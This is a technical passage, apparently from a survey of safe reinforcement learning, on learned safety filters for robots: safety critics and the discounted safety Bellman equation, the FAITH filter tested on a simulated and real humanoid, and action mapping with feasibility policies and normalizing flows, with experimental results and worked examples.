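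| Steps recorded beforehand | 30,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Time to train one filter | About 40 minutes | About 7 hours |

Eisele and colleagues compared Dyna-SAuR with PPO-Lagrangian, the reinforcement learning version of discriminating hyperplanes, and Infoprop-Dyna, which also learns a model but has no safeguard. Over ten runs per task, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than each of the others, and no Dyna-SAuR run on CartPole had more than one. Of the three safe methods, Dyna-SAuR earned the highest reward on CartPole and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian on Walker. Infoprop-Dyna earned more on both tasks, but it did not have to stay within the safety limits.

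In tests that removed one part of the method at a time, the mapping from $u$ mattered most. When the network had to output $w$ and $b$ directly, it did not learn a reliable filter on either task, and on Walker this version had the most failures and the lowest reward. Without the penalty on $|u|$, the CartPole filter still worked well but was stricter, and the agent received less reward. Without the special choice of starting states, failures increased on both tasks.

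The failure counts leave out the steps recorded beforehand, which the researchers collected without any safety constraints. The comparison is fair to the two methods without a learned model, since they got the same number of steps before counting began. But anyone who wants to train a real robot safely would have to get this data somehow. At 50 steps per second, four million steps are about 22 hours of movement. For Walker, the data came from a partly trained walking policy with added noise, and every other action was completely random.

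Walker needs so much data partly because of its six action dimensions. A half-space contains many actions that the agent has never tried, and the filter can accept them only if the model's predictions are certain for all of them. The data must therefore cover the action space densely, even if they cover only a small part of the state space. CartPole, with one action dimension, needed less than a hundredth as many steps, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

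Exploration was harder for Walker too. The agent learned a way of walking that was not in the original data, but its reward then stopped improving, and the region where the model was certain grew less than for CartPole. Eisele and colleagues consider this a limitation of the method for systems with many dimensions, and suggest that the agent should seek out data that would improve the model.

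## Learning a safety score for every action

A safety critic can describe a safe action set that is curved or in separate pieces, which a flat boundary cannot. It is a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a score for the worst harm that will follow even if the agent then behaves as safely as possible. The learned safe action set for a state contains every action that scores at most zero.

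The designer first defines the harm $H(s)$ of a single state, which is positive if the state violates a constraint and negative otherwise. The harm is the safety margin $h(s)$ from the earlier sections with its sign reversed. For the robot 10 metres from a wall, the harm can be the robot's position relative to the wall's surface, which is −10 at the start and would be 1 if the robot ended up 1 metre past it.

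This robot moves at 4 metres per second and chooses a new acceleration every half second. If it brakes fully at once, it stops 2 metres short of the wall, so full braking scores −2. If it coasts for half a second and then brakes fully, it stops exactly at the wall, so coasting scores 0. Full throttle scores 2.25, because the robot would then overshoot the wall by 2.25 metres even with full braking afterwards. In general, an acceleration of $a$ scores $2.125a + 0.125a^2$. The score is at most zero for accelerations from −1 to 0, which is the safe action set from the first section.

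The distance to the wall alone would give all these actions the same score. In *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a critic that scored states and actions worked better than using the robot's exact distance to an obstacle.

### The safety Bellman equation

The worst harm over a whole run is either the harm now or the worst harm from the next step on, whichever is larger. The agent cannot change the harm now, but it can limit the later harm by choosing the next action with the lowest score. If $f(s,a)$ is the next state, then

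$$Q(s,a) = \max\Big\{H(s),\ \min_{a'} Q\big(f(s,a),a'\big)\Big\}.$$

This is the equation for $V(s)$ from the section on action dimensions, with the signs reversed and the first action left as an input. A filter can use $Q$ to compare actions directly, but with only $V$ it would need a model to predict the next state for each action.

Critics for rewards use a similar equation with a sum in place of the maximum:

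$$Q_r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_r\big(f(s,a),a'\big).$$

Harm should not be summed over steps, because good steps can cancel out bad ones. If a robot stays 1 metre clear of a wall for nine steps and then goes 1 metre too far, its harms add up to −8 even though it has crashed, while their maximum is 1. However, the maximum does not measure how long a violation lasts.

Random disturbances complicate this definition. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) point out in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* that randomness gives most states some risk of a violation, so the expected worst harm is a poor measure of whether a hard constraint will be met. One solution is to set the harm to 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, which makes the score the probability of ever violating the constraint.

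### Discounting and its bias

The safety Bellman equation has many wrong solutions. For example, if the harm never exceeds 100, a score of 100 for every state and action satisfies the equation, because the larger of $H(s)$ and 100 is always 100. Training would never correct a network that started with these scores.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this problem with a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1:

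$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,H(s) + \gamma \max\Big\{H(s),\ \min_{a'} Q\big(f(s,a),a'\big)\Big\}.$$

One can read $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues after the current step. If it ends, only the current harm counts. Each update now shrinks the difference between any two sets of scores to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, a property called contraction. For example, if the harm is −10 everywhere and $\gamma$ is 0.9, a wrong score of 100 falls to 89 after one update and 79.1 after two, and approaches −10 with further updates. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses contraction to show that the equation for states and actions has exactly one solution.

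However, discounted scores are too optimistic. The present harm is never larger than the maximum, so mixing it in can only lower the score. Suppose a robot is certain to fall in $n$ steps, and the harm is −1 until then and 1 afterwards. The true score is 1, but the discounted score is $2\gamma^n - 1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is negative if the fall is more than 68 steps away. At 50 steps per second, the critic would therefore score a fall 1.5 seconds ahead as avoidable. Raising $\gamma$ during training reduces the bias but weakens the contraction.

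Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) derive a related equation for robots that must reach a goal without an accident in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*. Discounting in this equation errs on the side of caution, because an episode that ends early counts as a failure to reach the goal. They note that the equation for safety alone has no such guarantee.

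Learning from one step at a time is also slow, because each update carries information about an accident back by only that step. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well critics could predict whether a simulated humanoid would fall or be hit by an obstacle under its existing controller. These critics scored states, not actions. A standard one-step critic classified 49 to 60 per cent of the unsafe states as safe, depending on the task. Their own method, which takes the largest harm recorded over a random number of steps (100 on average) before relying on the critic's estimate, had an error rate of 0.2 to 6.5 per cent. They attribute the difference to the slow spread of information, though the bias from discounting may have contributed.

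On recordings from a real humanoid, the new method did much worse than in simulation, missing 20 per cent of unsafe states in the balance task and 31 per cent in the collision task. It was still more accurate than the one-step critic, which missed 45 and 72 per cent. For balance, an average of two steps worked slightly better than an average of 100, possibly because noisy joint sensors made the distant future hard to predict.

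### Critics that reject and resample

According to Ganai and colleagues, engineers had used grid-based Hamilton-Jacobi analysis for systems with at most about six state variables. Fisac and colleagues used the discounted equation to learn safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. By 2022, researchers had trained such critics on laser scans with 112 numbers per state.

Other researchers started from ordinary reinforcement learning and scored actions by their probability of failure. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) first trained the agent and its critic on an easier task where failures were acceptable, such as walking at 0.3 metres per second in simulation. The agent then learned a harder task, such as walking at 0.4 metres per second. At each step, the program drew several actions from the policy, discarded those with too high a score,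 and picked one of the rest. If none remained, it took the lowest-scoring action.

The four-legged robot fell about 5 per cent of the time while learning the faster walk, roughly a third as often as without the critic. With the critic, a simulated hand with 24 joints dropped a cube less often than with any other method tested, but an agent without a critic turned the cube better. In a maze with two lava pits, an agent whose threshold allowed a failure probability of 0.05 walked around the pits, and one whose threshold allowed 0.2 crossed the narrow bridge between them.

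In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) sampled up to 100 actions per step and executed the lowest-scoring one below the threshold. Failure rates were up to 50 per cent lower than with earlier methods, and the agents performed their tasks about as well or better. Some failures occurred even with a threshold of zero, mainly early in training, when the critic was still inaccurate.

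When actions have many dimensions, uniform random sampling rarely finds a small set of safe actions, as in the earlier example of the ball-shaped power limit. Sampling from a trained policy helps if its proposals are usually safe, but not if they are all close to the same dangerous action.

Another option is to use the critic as a constraint and calculate the closest action that satisfies it. *Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) does this for people driving in a racing simulator. Its filter solves a small optimisation problem 30 times a second. It limits how much of the remaining safety margin each action can use up, so it starts to correct gently before the car reaches the edge of the safe states. In a study with 83 people, driving was safer with the filter than without assistance, and drivers felt more in control than with a filter that took over completely at the last moment.

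This system had only three action dimensions: steering, throttle and brake. The critic needed more than three weeks of training. The safety guarantee holds only if the critic's scores are valid, and Oh and colleagues did not try to prove that they are. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) also describes a filter that needs no model of the system, and this one is meant to require few changes to standard learning algorithms.

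### FAITH: a network in place of the search

In October 2026, *FAITH* introduced a method that trains a neural network to correct actions, so the robot does not have to search for a safe action at every step. The method uses four networks: a safety critic, a backup actor, a filter and a task policy.

The critic's Bellman equation requires the lowest score in the next state, and finding it would take another search. The backup actor therefore learns to output the action with the lowest score, which the program inserts into the discounted equation. If this action in the next state $s'$ is $\mu(s')$, the critic learns to predict

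$$y = (1-\gamma)H(s) + \gamma\max\{H(s),\ Q(s',\mu(s'))\}.$$

The program calculates $y$ with a slowly changing copy of the critic, which keeps the target stable.

The filter takes the state and the proposed action $a$ and outputs a correction. The program adds this correction to the proposal and clips the result to the action space. During training, the executed action $\hat a$ should minimise

$$\|\hat a - a\|^2 + \lambda\,\big[\,Q(s,\hat a) + \delta\,\big]_+ ,$$

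where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero and $\delta$ is a safety margin. The first term keeps corrections small, and the second penalises actions that score above $-\delta$. The weight $\lambda$ increases during training.

Suppose the robot 10 metres from the wall proposes full throttle, and $\delta$ is 0. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is lowest at an acceleration of 0.44, which would carry the robot 0.96 metres too far. For any $\lambda$ above about 0.94, the loss is lowest at an acceleration of exactly 0, the closest safe action.

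In some states no action passes, for example because someone has pushed the robot too hard. A filter that looks for the closest acceptable action then has no answer, but the loss still has a minimum. Let $\hat a$ be the action that minimises it and $a_Q$ the action with the lowest score. The loss of $\hat a$ cannot exceed that of $a_Q$, so

$$\|\hat a - a\|^2 + \lambda Q(s,\hat a) \ \le\ \|a_Q - a\|^2 + \lambda Q(s,a_Q).$$

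The distance $\|a_Q - a\|$ is at most the diameter $D$ of the action space, which is the largest distance between any two actions. Dropping the first term and rearranging gives

$$0 \ \le\ Q(s,\hat a) - Q(s,a_Q) \ \le\ \frac{D^2}{\lambda}.$$

With a large enough $\lambda$, the filter therefore comes close to the least harmful action without a separate emergency controller. The required $\lambda$ grows with the number of action dimensions. If every command ranges from −1 to 1, $D^2$ is 4 for one command and 116 for 29, so guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 requires a $\lambda$ of 40 for one command and 1,160 for 29. The bound applies only to an action that minimises the loss exactly, and a trained network only approximates that action. The bound also applies to the harm the critic predicts, which may differ from the real harm.

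The task policy learns with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, while the filter corrects its actions. The policy's reward contains no safety penalty, so a single network does not have to balance task performance against safety. The filter effectively becomes part of the system that the policy controls. The theorem on perfect filters in the section on abstract models shows that, if the filter were perfect, the best policy trained this way would get as much reward as the best safe policy.

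*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) avoids a separate filter because filters can intervene abruptly when a policy doesn't account for safety. The method trains a joint score in which the safety value caps the reward the agent can collect. The trained policies had almost no violations in simulated tests.

### Double integrator and Safety Gym

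The first test of FAITH was a double integrator, the robot problem with a wall on each side. The agent controls an acceleration between −1 and 1 and must keep its position between −1 and 1, but its reward is highest at −2 and 2. The optimal solution is known, so the researchers could measure how close the method came to it.

They compared it with four other approaches. The first subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward. The second, RCRL, adjusts the weight of safety during training, and the third alternates between raising the reward and reducing violations. The fourth, ROCBF, filters actions with a reduced-order model that ignores the acceleration limit.

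FAITH stayed safe from every starting state where this was possible, in all three training runs. Its average return was −220.6, compared with −219.4 for the optimal controller. When the policy also trained with the ROCBF filter, the return was −241.4 at a cautious setting. In 350 of the 4,096 test episodes, a violation was unavoidable from the start. In these episodes, FAITH and an agent with a large fixed penalty both had average peak harm as low as the optimum.

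The second test used a car from Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated tasks. FAITH was the only method without violations. The researchers also removed or changed parts of the method, with these results:

| Version | Safe episodes, double integrator | Safe episodes, car | Return, car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 100% | 19.2 |
| Policy trained without the filter | 97.5% | 98.4% | 9.0 |
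| No data from the backup actor | 83.9% | 97.7% | 18.2 |
| Random search in place of the filter network | 100% | 96.9% | 18.8 |
| Maximum $\lambda$ reduced to a quarter | 0.01% | 95.3% | 19.0 |
| Maximum $\lambda$ doubled | 100% | 100% | 17.9 |

Training the policy with the filter mattered most for the car's reward. On the double integrator, a $\lambda$ that was too small made almost every episode unsafe, as one would expect from a filter that trades safety off against other goals. Halving the maximum $\lambda$ had little effect on either task.

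The random search tested 1,025 actions with the same critic and executed the closest one that passed. It took 18 times as long as the network and was less safe for the car. The search may have been less safe because it can pick an action that the critic accepts by mistake, while a network that has to work for many states is less likely to exploit a single error.

A trained filter can also work with a new policy. When the researchers kept the filter fixed and trained another policy with it, safety was 99.98 per cent for the double integrator and 100 per cent for the car.

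### A humanoid with 29 joints

The largest test used a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 action dimensions. It had to stay out of protected regions, which could represent people, and it detected them with 64 simulated laser beams. The harm was the greatest depth to which any part of its body entered a region. Falling did not count as a violation.

In Walking-Avoid, the robot started at rest and followed walking commands. In Push-Avoid, it also received a push at the start. The comparison filter, ROCBF, treated the robot as a point and corrected only its walking commands. A higher setting let the robot approach a region faster.

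| Method | Safe episodes, Walking-Avoid | Return, Walking-Avoid | Safe episodes, Push-Avoid | Return, Push-Avoid | Average peak harm, Push-Avoid* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 | 0.253 |
| ROCBF, setting 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 | 0.172 |
| ROCBF, setting 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 | 0.165 |
| ROCBF, setting 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 | 60.11% | 116 | 0.166 |
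| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 | 0.153 |

*In episodes where every method violated the constraint.

In Walking-Avoid, FAITH kept the robot safe in 99.95 per cent of episodes, with about two violations in 4,096 episodes, while earning 97 per cent of the unfiltered return. The strictest ROCBF filter was equally safe but earned only 86 per cent. With setting 1, ROCBF earned almost exactly as much as FAITH and had about 12 violations, so FAITH's advantage over a well-tuned simple filter was small.

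Push-Avoid depends more on the whole body. FAITH had the highest safety rate, but its lead over the strictest ROCBF filter was only about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. More distinctively, when a push was too strong, the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the protected region. Nobody had programmed this behaviour or rewarded it directly, although a separate penalty encouraged the robot to protect its head and hands. Falling also explains the lower return.

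The comparison does not isolate the effect of the learned score, because FAITH's policy trained with its filter, while ROCBF corrected a policy that trained without a filter. The paper reports how much results varied between episodes, but not between training runs of the humanoid.

The researchers then ran the controller on a real G1, with boxes marking the protected region. The robot kept its balance after a light push and fell away from the boxes after a strong one. The researchers reported no safety statistics for these demonstrations.

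*FAITH* states that the controller has no formal guarantee because of discounting, a finite $\lambda$ and learning errors. The learned score is an estimate, so even 4,096 safe episodes would not certify the controller as safe. Certification requires the separate methods covered in "What can be certified about a learned set". The tests also did not account for how badly a collision would injure someone.

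### How critics fail

A critic is least reliable for actions it has rarely or never encountered in training, and picking the action with the lowest score makes this problem worse. Suppose a state has no safe action, and 1,000 candidate actions all have a true score of 0.5. If the critic's errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.2, about six actions will score below zero. Picking the lowest score will select one of them, so the state will appear safe. Training with the Bellman equation then spreads this error to the states that lead there.

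Bharadhwaj and colleagues counter this optimism during training. They fit the scores to the data, but also raise the scores of actions that the current policy proposes and lower those of recorded actions, so an action that the policy often proposes but has never tried tends to look dangerous. For the humanoid, FAITH instead penalised the backup actor when its actions differed from recorded ones.

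Another safeguard is to train an ensemble of several critics and have a cautious filter use the highest of their scores. In the example, if two critics with independent errors both had to accept an action, the expected number of wrongly accepted actions would fall from six to 0.04. In practice, critics that learn from the same data often share errors, so the benefit is smaller. Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared their method with an ensemble. Both reduced failures to almost zero, but the ensemble took longer.

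Even for familiar actions, a small error near the boundary can turn a rejection into an acceptance. A margin protects against errors up to its size. If the critic for the robot near the wall can be wrong by 0.2 metres, requiring a score of at most −0.2 rules out accelerations above about −0.09. This removes about 9 per cent of the robot's safe action set. To choose the margin, the engineer has to know how large the errors can be.

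A critic also needs examples of failure, which become rare once the filter works. If it trains only on recent data, its scores for dangerous actions can become less accurate until the filter accepts those actions again. FAITH therefore keeps old unsafe and near-boundary data, and sometimes lets the backup actor control the system so that the critic can train on the results of that actor's actions. Oh and colleagues deliberately drove their simulated car into dangerous situations, because each episode began with the car standing still on the track.

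Old data can have the opposite effect on critics that predict how the current agent will behave. If an early, poor policy took a cautious action and then crashed, the data make the cautious action look dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this by training their critic on recent episodes in which the filter was active. During the first phase of training, they also prefer actions just below the threshold, where the critic has the most to learn. FAITH can make better use of old data because its training target assumes that the backup actor takes over after the recorded action, whatever the old policy did next.

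## Learning to generate every feasible action

A safety critic scores one action at a time, so a robot still has to search for an action that passes or train a second network to correct its proposals. *Learning to Generate All Feasible Actions* (Theile, Bernardini and colleagues, 2024) introduced action mapping, a method that aims to propose only feasible actions. A network called the feasibility policy takes the state and a short list of numbers, called a code, and outputs an action. Ideally, the codes produce every feasible action and no others. Another network, the objective policy, then learns the task by choosing codes.

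The robot with an obstacle straight ahead has to steer at least 0.4 to the left or right on a scale from −1 to 1. If the code $z$ also ranges from −1 to 1, a perfect feasibility policy could output $0.4 + 0.6z$ for positive codes and $-0.4 + 0.6z$ for negative ones. The codes 0.5 and −0.5 then steer the robot 0.7 to opposite sides, and no code makes it drive straight on.

This turns a constrained learning problem into an unconstrained one. If $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$, and $\pi_f$ is the feasibility policy, the objective policy faces a system with

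$$P_f(s'\,|\,s,z) = P\big(s'\,|\,s,\pi_f(s,z)\big).$$

Every code is allowed, so any standard algorithm can train the objective policy. The same feasibility policy can serve several tasks with the same constraints. For convex sets, engineers can calculate the map from codes to feasible actions exactly, as Richter, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) do in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping*. A learned map is mainly useful for sets that are not convex, including those made of separate pieces.

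### Training on a feasibility model

The feasibility policy usually learns from a feasibility model, a program $g(s,a)$ that returns 1 if an action is feasible and 0 if not. The policy needs no data from the real system, but it can only learn the set of actions that $g$ accepts. If $g$ is a cautious check on an abstract model, this set is the verified safe action set, and the policy also learns to exclude any safe actions that the check rejects.

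The feasibility policy should not favour any action before the task is known, so random codes should produce all feasible actions equally often. The target is therefore a uniform distribution:

$$p(a|s) = \frac{g(s,a)}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \int g(s,a)\,da.$$

Here $Z(s)$ is the volume of the feasible set. For the steering robot it is 1.2, the total length of the two intervals.

In each training step, the program picks a random state, draws random codes and turns them into actions $a_1, \dots, a_N$. To compare these with the target, it needs the probability density $q$ with which the network generates each action, but the network does not output this number. The program estimates it by placing a small Gaussian bump $k_\sigma$ of width $\sigma$ on every generated action and averaging the bumps, a method called kernel density estimation:

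$$\hat q_\sigma(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} k_\sigma(a - a_i).$$

The program then adds random noise to the actions and tests the noisy versions $a^*_1, \dots, a^*_M$ with the feasibility model. The noise lets it find feasible actions that it does not yet generate. In the experiments of Theile and colleagues, training without noise did not converge.

The noisy actions also provide an estimate of the volume $Z$. Simply counting the feasible ones would not work, because they are unevenly spread. Importance sampling corrects for this by dividing each feasible action by the density $\hat q_{\sigma'}$ with which the program drew it:

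$$\hat Z = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{g(s,a^*_j)}{\hat q_{\sigma'}(a^*_j)}.$$

Suppose 80 per cent of the steering robot's noisy actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 20 per cent evenly between −1 and 0. The densities are 0.8 and 0.2, so each action has a weight of 1.25 in the first range and 5 in the second. Feasible actions in the first range make up 48 per cent of all the noisy actions, and those in the second make up 12 per cent. Each range therefore contributes 0.6, and the sum is the correct volume of 1.2.

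Finally, the program changes the network to make $q$ more similar to $p$. It measures their difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, whose gradient contains the factor

$$\log\frac{2\hat q}{\hat p + \hat q}$$

for each noisy action. If the action is infeasible, $\hat p$ is 0 and the factor is $\log 2$, which pushes generated actions away. If the action is feasible but the network generates it too rarely, the factor is negative and pulls generated actions closer.

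### Separate pieces and the choice of divergence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is a more common measure of how much two distributions differ, and it has two directions:

$$\text{forward: } \int p\log\frac{p}{q}\,da, \qquad \text{reverse: } \int q\log\frac{q}{p}\,da.$$

Forward KL is large if the network misses feasible actions, and reverse KL is large if it generates infeasible ones. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average and is never larger than $\log 2$, about 0.69. For the steering robot, three imperfect feasibility policies would score as follows (lower is better):

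| Actions generated | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one of the two feasible sides | Infinite | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| The whole range from −1 to 1 | 0.51 | Infinite | 0.16 |
| Both sides, with 1 per cent in between | 0.01 | Infinite | 0.003 |

The third policy is the most useful, and a neural network can hardly do better. The network's output changes continuously with the code, so its actions form one connected set, as *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (2022) explains for such generators. The output therefore has to pass through infeasible actions to get from one side of the obstacle to the other. If it changes by 40 for every unit of code, 1 per cent of the codes give actions in the gap of 0.8. *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues, 2022) proves that these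 generators need steep slopes to fit separate pieces. However, a common way to stabilise their training is to limit the slopes.

Reverse KL most heavily penalises the actions that a network has to generate in such a gap, so the network tends to cover only a single piece. A real program has to cap the infinite values, and a small enough gap may then be acceptable. In the first experiment by Theile and colleagues, the state consisted of three random circles in a square, and any point inside a circle was a feasible action. With reverse KL, the network tended to fill only one circle, even when the circles overlapped. With forward KL and Jensen-Shannon, it spread its points over all three circles, with fewer points outside them under Jensen-Shannon.

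The second experiment had four action dimensions. A robot in the middle of a map chose a curve by its endpoint and one point that bent it. A curve was feasible if it touched no obstacle, did not bend too sharply and had an acceptable length. On a random map not used in training, 254 of 256 generated curves were feasible, and the other two probably lay between two groups of feasible curves. On a map with four small groups of feasible curves far apart, the network found all four but produced more infeasible curves.

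### Learning from trials instead of a model

In the third experiment, a simulated gripper had to pick up objects seen by a camera. Each grasp had a position and an angle, and was feasible if it would succeed. The program had no feasibility model to query, so it used a critic trained on recorded attempts to predict success. For each new attempt, the feasibility policy proposed several grasps, and the gripper tried the one whose success the critic predicted with the least certainty.

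Training started with 80,000 recorded examples and continued for a million attempts. The researchers compared the three divergences with a maximum-entropy method, which rewards successful and varied actions, and a generative adversarial network (GAN), which imitates successful grasps. All numbers are percentages averaged over three runs. The last column shows how often the network chose its least-used group of grasps for an H-shaped object, which has five separate groups of feasible grasps.

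| Method | Successful grasps, all shapes | Successful grasps, box not used in training | Least-used group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon | 89.5 | 70.4 | 9.7 |
| Forward KL | 85.0 | 62.9 | 9.3 |
| Reverse KL | 82.3 | 48.4 | 5.6 |
| Maximum entropy | 85.6 | 52.6 | 0.0 |
| GAN | 66.0 | 22.4 | 1.7 |

The maximum-entropy method succeeded about as often as forward KL but almost always chose actions from the same group. Reverse KL unexpectedly found all five groups. The researchers suspect that the critic's early estimate was too imprecise to separate the groups and covered all five, so the network was already generating actions in each group when the critic learned to separate them.

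Theile and colleagues also tested a specialised method that scores every position and angle on a grid. With the camera directly above the object and both methods favouring their most promising grasps, the specialised method succeeded in 91.3 per cent of attempts and action mapping in 91.5 per cent. With a rotated and distorted image, the specialised method's success rate fell to 32.8 per cent, while action mapping's was 88.0 per cent.

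Learning from trials avoids the conservatism of an abstract model, but it requires many failures. A failed grasp in a simulator does no harm, whereas collecting failures with a drone near a wall could be as dangerous as the accidents the method is supposed to prevent.

### A robot arm and an aircraft

The first paper trained only feasibility policies. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues, 2024) added the objective policy and tested the complete method on two simulated tasks.

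The objective policy draws its codes from a Gaussian distribution, which makes it easier to explore separate options. If the steering robot drew its actions directly from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, about 82 per cent of them would steer it into the obstacle. If it draws codes from the same distribution, a perfect feasibility policy maps half of them to actions that steer left and half to actions that steer right. The task's critic must also score codes rather than actions. When the researchers had it score actions, action mapping did no better than standard training, probably because the critic never learned about infeasible actions and gave poor guidance near the boundary.

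In the first task, an arm with seven joints had to reach a target position and orientation among up to 20 spherical obstacles. The action was a change of all seven joint angles. The model ignored inertia, so the arm could stop at any time, and checking a single step was enough. In this case, the feasibility model was perfect. The researchers trained three agents per method with PPO and compared action mapping with four ways of using the same model or penalising violations:

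- Action replacement, which kept the arm still whenever the agent proposed an infeasible action, led to very slow learning at first, because it replaced most proposals.
- Resampling, which draws new actions until one passes, learned quickly and then became unstable.
- PPO-Lagrangian reduced violations but earned about as much reward as ordinary PPO.
- Action projection learned much faster than PPO. Action mapping earned slightly more reward than projection and caused fewer violations.

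In the second task, an aircraft flying at constant speed had to visit ten targets among 30 rectangular obstacles. It could not stop, so a perfect feasibility model would have been very hard to build. Each five-dimensional action described a curve, and the aircraft flew the first part of it before choosing another. The approximate model checked 64 points along each curve for obstacles and sharp turns. It also required the curve to be at least 2.5 times as long as the part the aircraft would fly, so that the check extended somewhat beyond that part.

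SAC, another standard algorithm, learned little on this task with or without resampling, and every episode ended in a violation. The Lagrangian version violated the constraints slightly less often but did not learn the task. Projection did much better, and action mapping did best. Action mapping's performance rose sharply a second time between 5 and 10 million steps. The researchers attribute this to the objective policy starting to plan around obstacles.

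Action mapping was also faster than projection, which solves an optimisation problem for each action. The table gives the total training time and the time to compute one action, on the fastest hardware set-up tested for each method.

| Method | Arm, training | Arm, one action | Aircraft, training | Aircraft, one action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 11.6 h | 0.87 ms | 13.0 h | 1.33 ms |
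| Projection | 23.5 h | 6.70 ms | 22.0 h | 8.06 ms |
| Action mapping | 16.8 h | 1.45 ms | 16.3 h | 2.28 ms |

The aircraft results depended on the quality of the feasibility model. When the model checked only four points per curve, action mapping was barely better than ordinary SAC. Performance improved with more points and levelled off at 32. Unlike the grasping results, these comparisons do not show how well action mapping works when it has to learn which actions are feasible from data.

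### Later work

*Continuous World Coverage Path Planning for Fixed-Wing UAVs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Theile, Zapata Rodriguez et al., 2025) applies action mapping to a simulated drone that has to photograph large areas. The action has six dimensions, and the feasibility model is again approximate. When the drone violates a constraint, the simulator subtracts a penalty and returns the drone to where it was before the action, which is impossible with a real drone. The feasibility policy sometimes behaved irregularly and made the task harder to learn. The paper does not compare the method with others.

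A normalizing flow, a different kind of network, removes the need for kernels. It is an invertible map, so a program can calculate the exact density of every action it generates. The program can also find the code for any given action and so measure recall, the share of feasible actions that have a valid code. *FlowPG* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2024) trained such maps on samples of feasible actions. With two action dimensions, 99.98 per cent of generated actions were feasible and recall was 97.85 per cent. In four tasks with three to six dimensions, between 85.6 and 97.3 per cent of generated actions were feasible, and recall was between 78 and 84 per cent. The maps for these four tasks left out around a fifth of the feasible actions, which is a new source of conservatism. A test that only counts how many generated outputs are feasible, such as the one that found 254 feasible curves out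 of 256, cannot detect this omission.

A second paper by Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2025), *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, removes the need for feasible samples. The method measures how far each generated action violates the constraints and trains the flow to reduce these violations while spreading its actions out. On eight simulated robot tasks, between 0.01 and 5.04 per cent of actions were infeasible before correction. The rate was lower than with the earlier flow on seven of the eight tasks.

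*Learning Safe Flow-Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks a robot arm's actions while a network is still generating them. The network plans 20 joint positions at a time, starting from feasible positions and moving them towards the final plan in several updates. If an update would leave the feasible set, the program shortens it. In simulation, all of the arm's steps were safe, compared with 78.25 per cent without the check. With the check, the arm completed the task in 11 of 30 attempts instead of 13, a difference that could be due to chance, and generating a plan took 1.345 seconds instead of 0.071. The method may become unreliable for sets that are far from convex, since a straight path between two feasible positions can then run through infeasible ones.

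### More dimensions

Kernel density estimates get worse with more action dimensions, because the generated actions are further apart. Suppose a program spreads 1,024 actions evenly over a box from −1 to 1 in every dimension, and each bump has a width of 0.1. The experiments with the arm and the aircraft used this sample size and width. An action in the middle of the box has on average 41 others within 0.2, twice that width, in every coordinate if there are two dimensions, but only 0.3 if there are five and 0.01 if there are seven. A smaller feasible set brings the actions closer together, which may be why the arm could still learn. With 29 dimensions, the actions would almost never have close neighbours. Wider bumps would help, but they blur the boundary and can hide narrow gaps. Theile and colleagues call the method very sensitive to the width.

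The bumps also keep the feasibility policy's actions away from the boundary of the feasible set. A bump centred on the boundary lies half outside the set, so training moves actions inwards. If this removed 0.1 from every side of a box with sides of 2, 59 per cent of the volume would remain in five dimensions and 5 per cent in 29. The margin can help when the model is approximate. Projection puts corrected actions exactly on the boundary, so the researchers had to add extra distance from obstacles when they used it with the aircraft's approximate model.

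A third problem arises if the feasible set is tiny. If none of the noisy actions is feasible, the estimated volume is zero and provides no direction for moving the program's actions. The size of a violation still provides one, as in the second paper on flows.

### A final check on the generated action

Theile and colleagues do not aim for guarantees. At 50 steps per second, a feasibility policy that is right 99 per cent of the time would choose an infeasible action every two seconds on average. A final safety check on the generated action can restore the guarantee from the first section, as long as a verified replacement is available for every action that fails it.

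For the robot arm, the replacement action was to stay still. Action mapping with this final check had no violations and the highest reward of all the methods. A replacement is harder to find for an aircraft. The aircraft could continue along the last accepted curve, which extends at least another 1.5 steps, but after that it would need another plan, such as circling in clear air. The program could also try another code, but *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies* (2024) notes that redrawing in a related method may fail if the feasible set is small.

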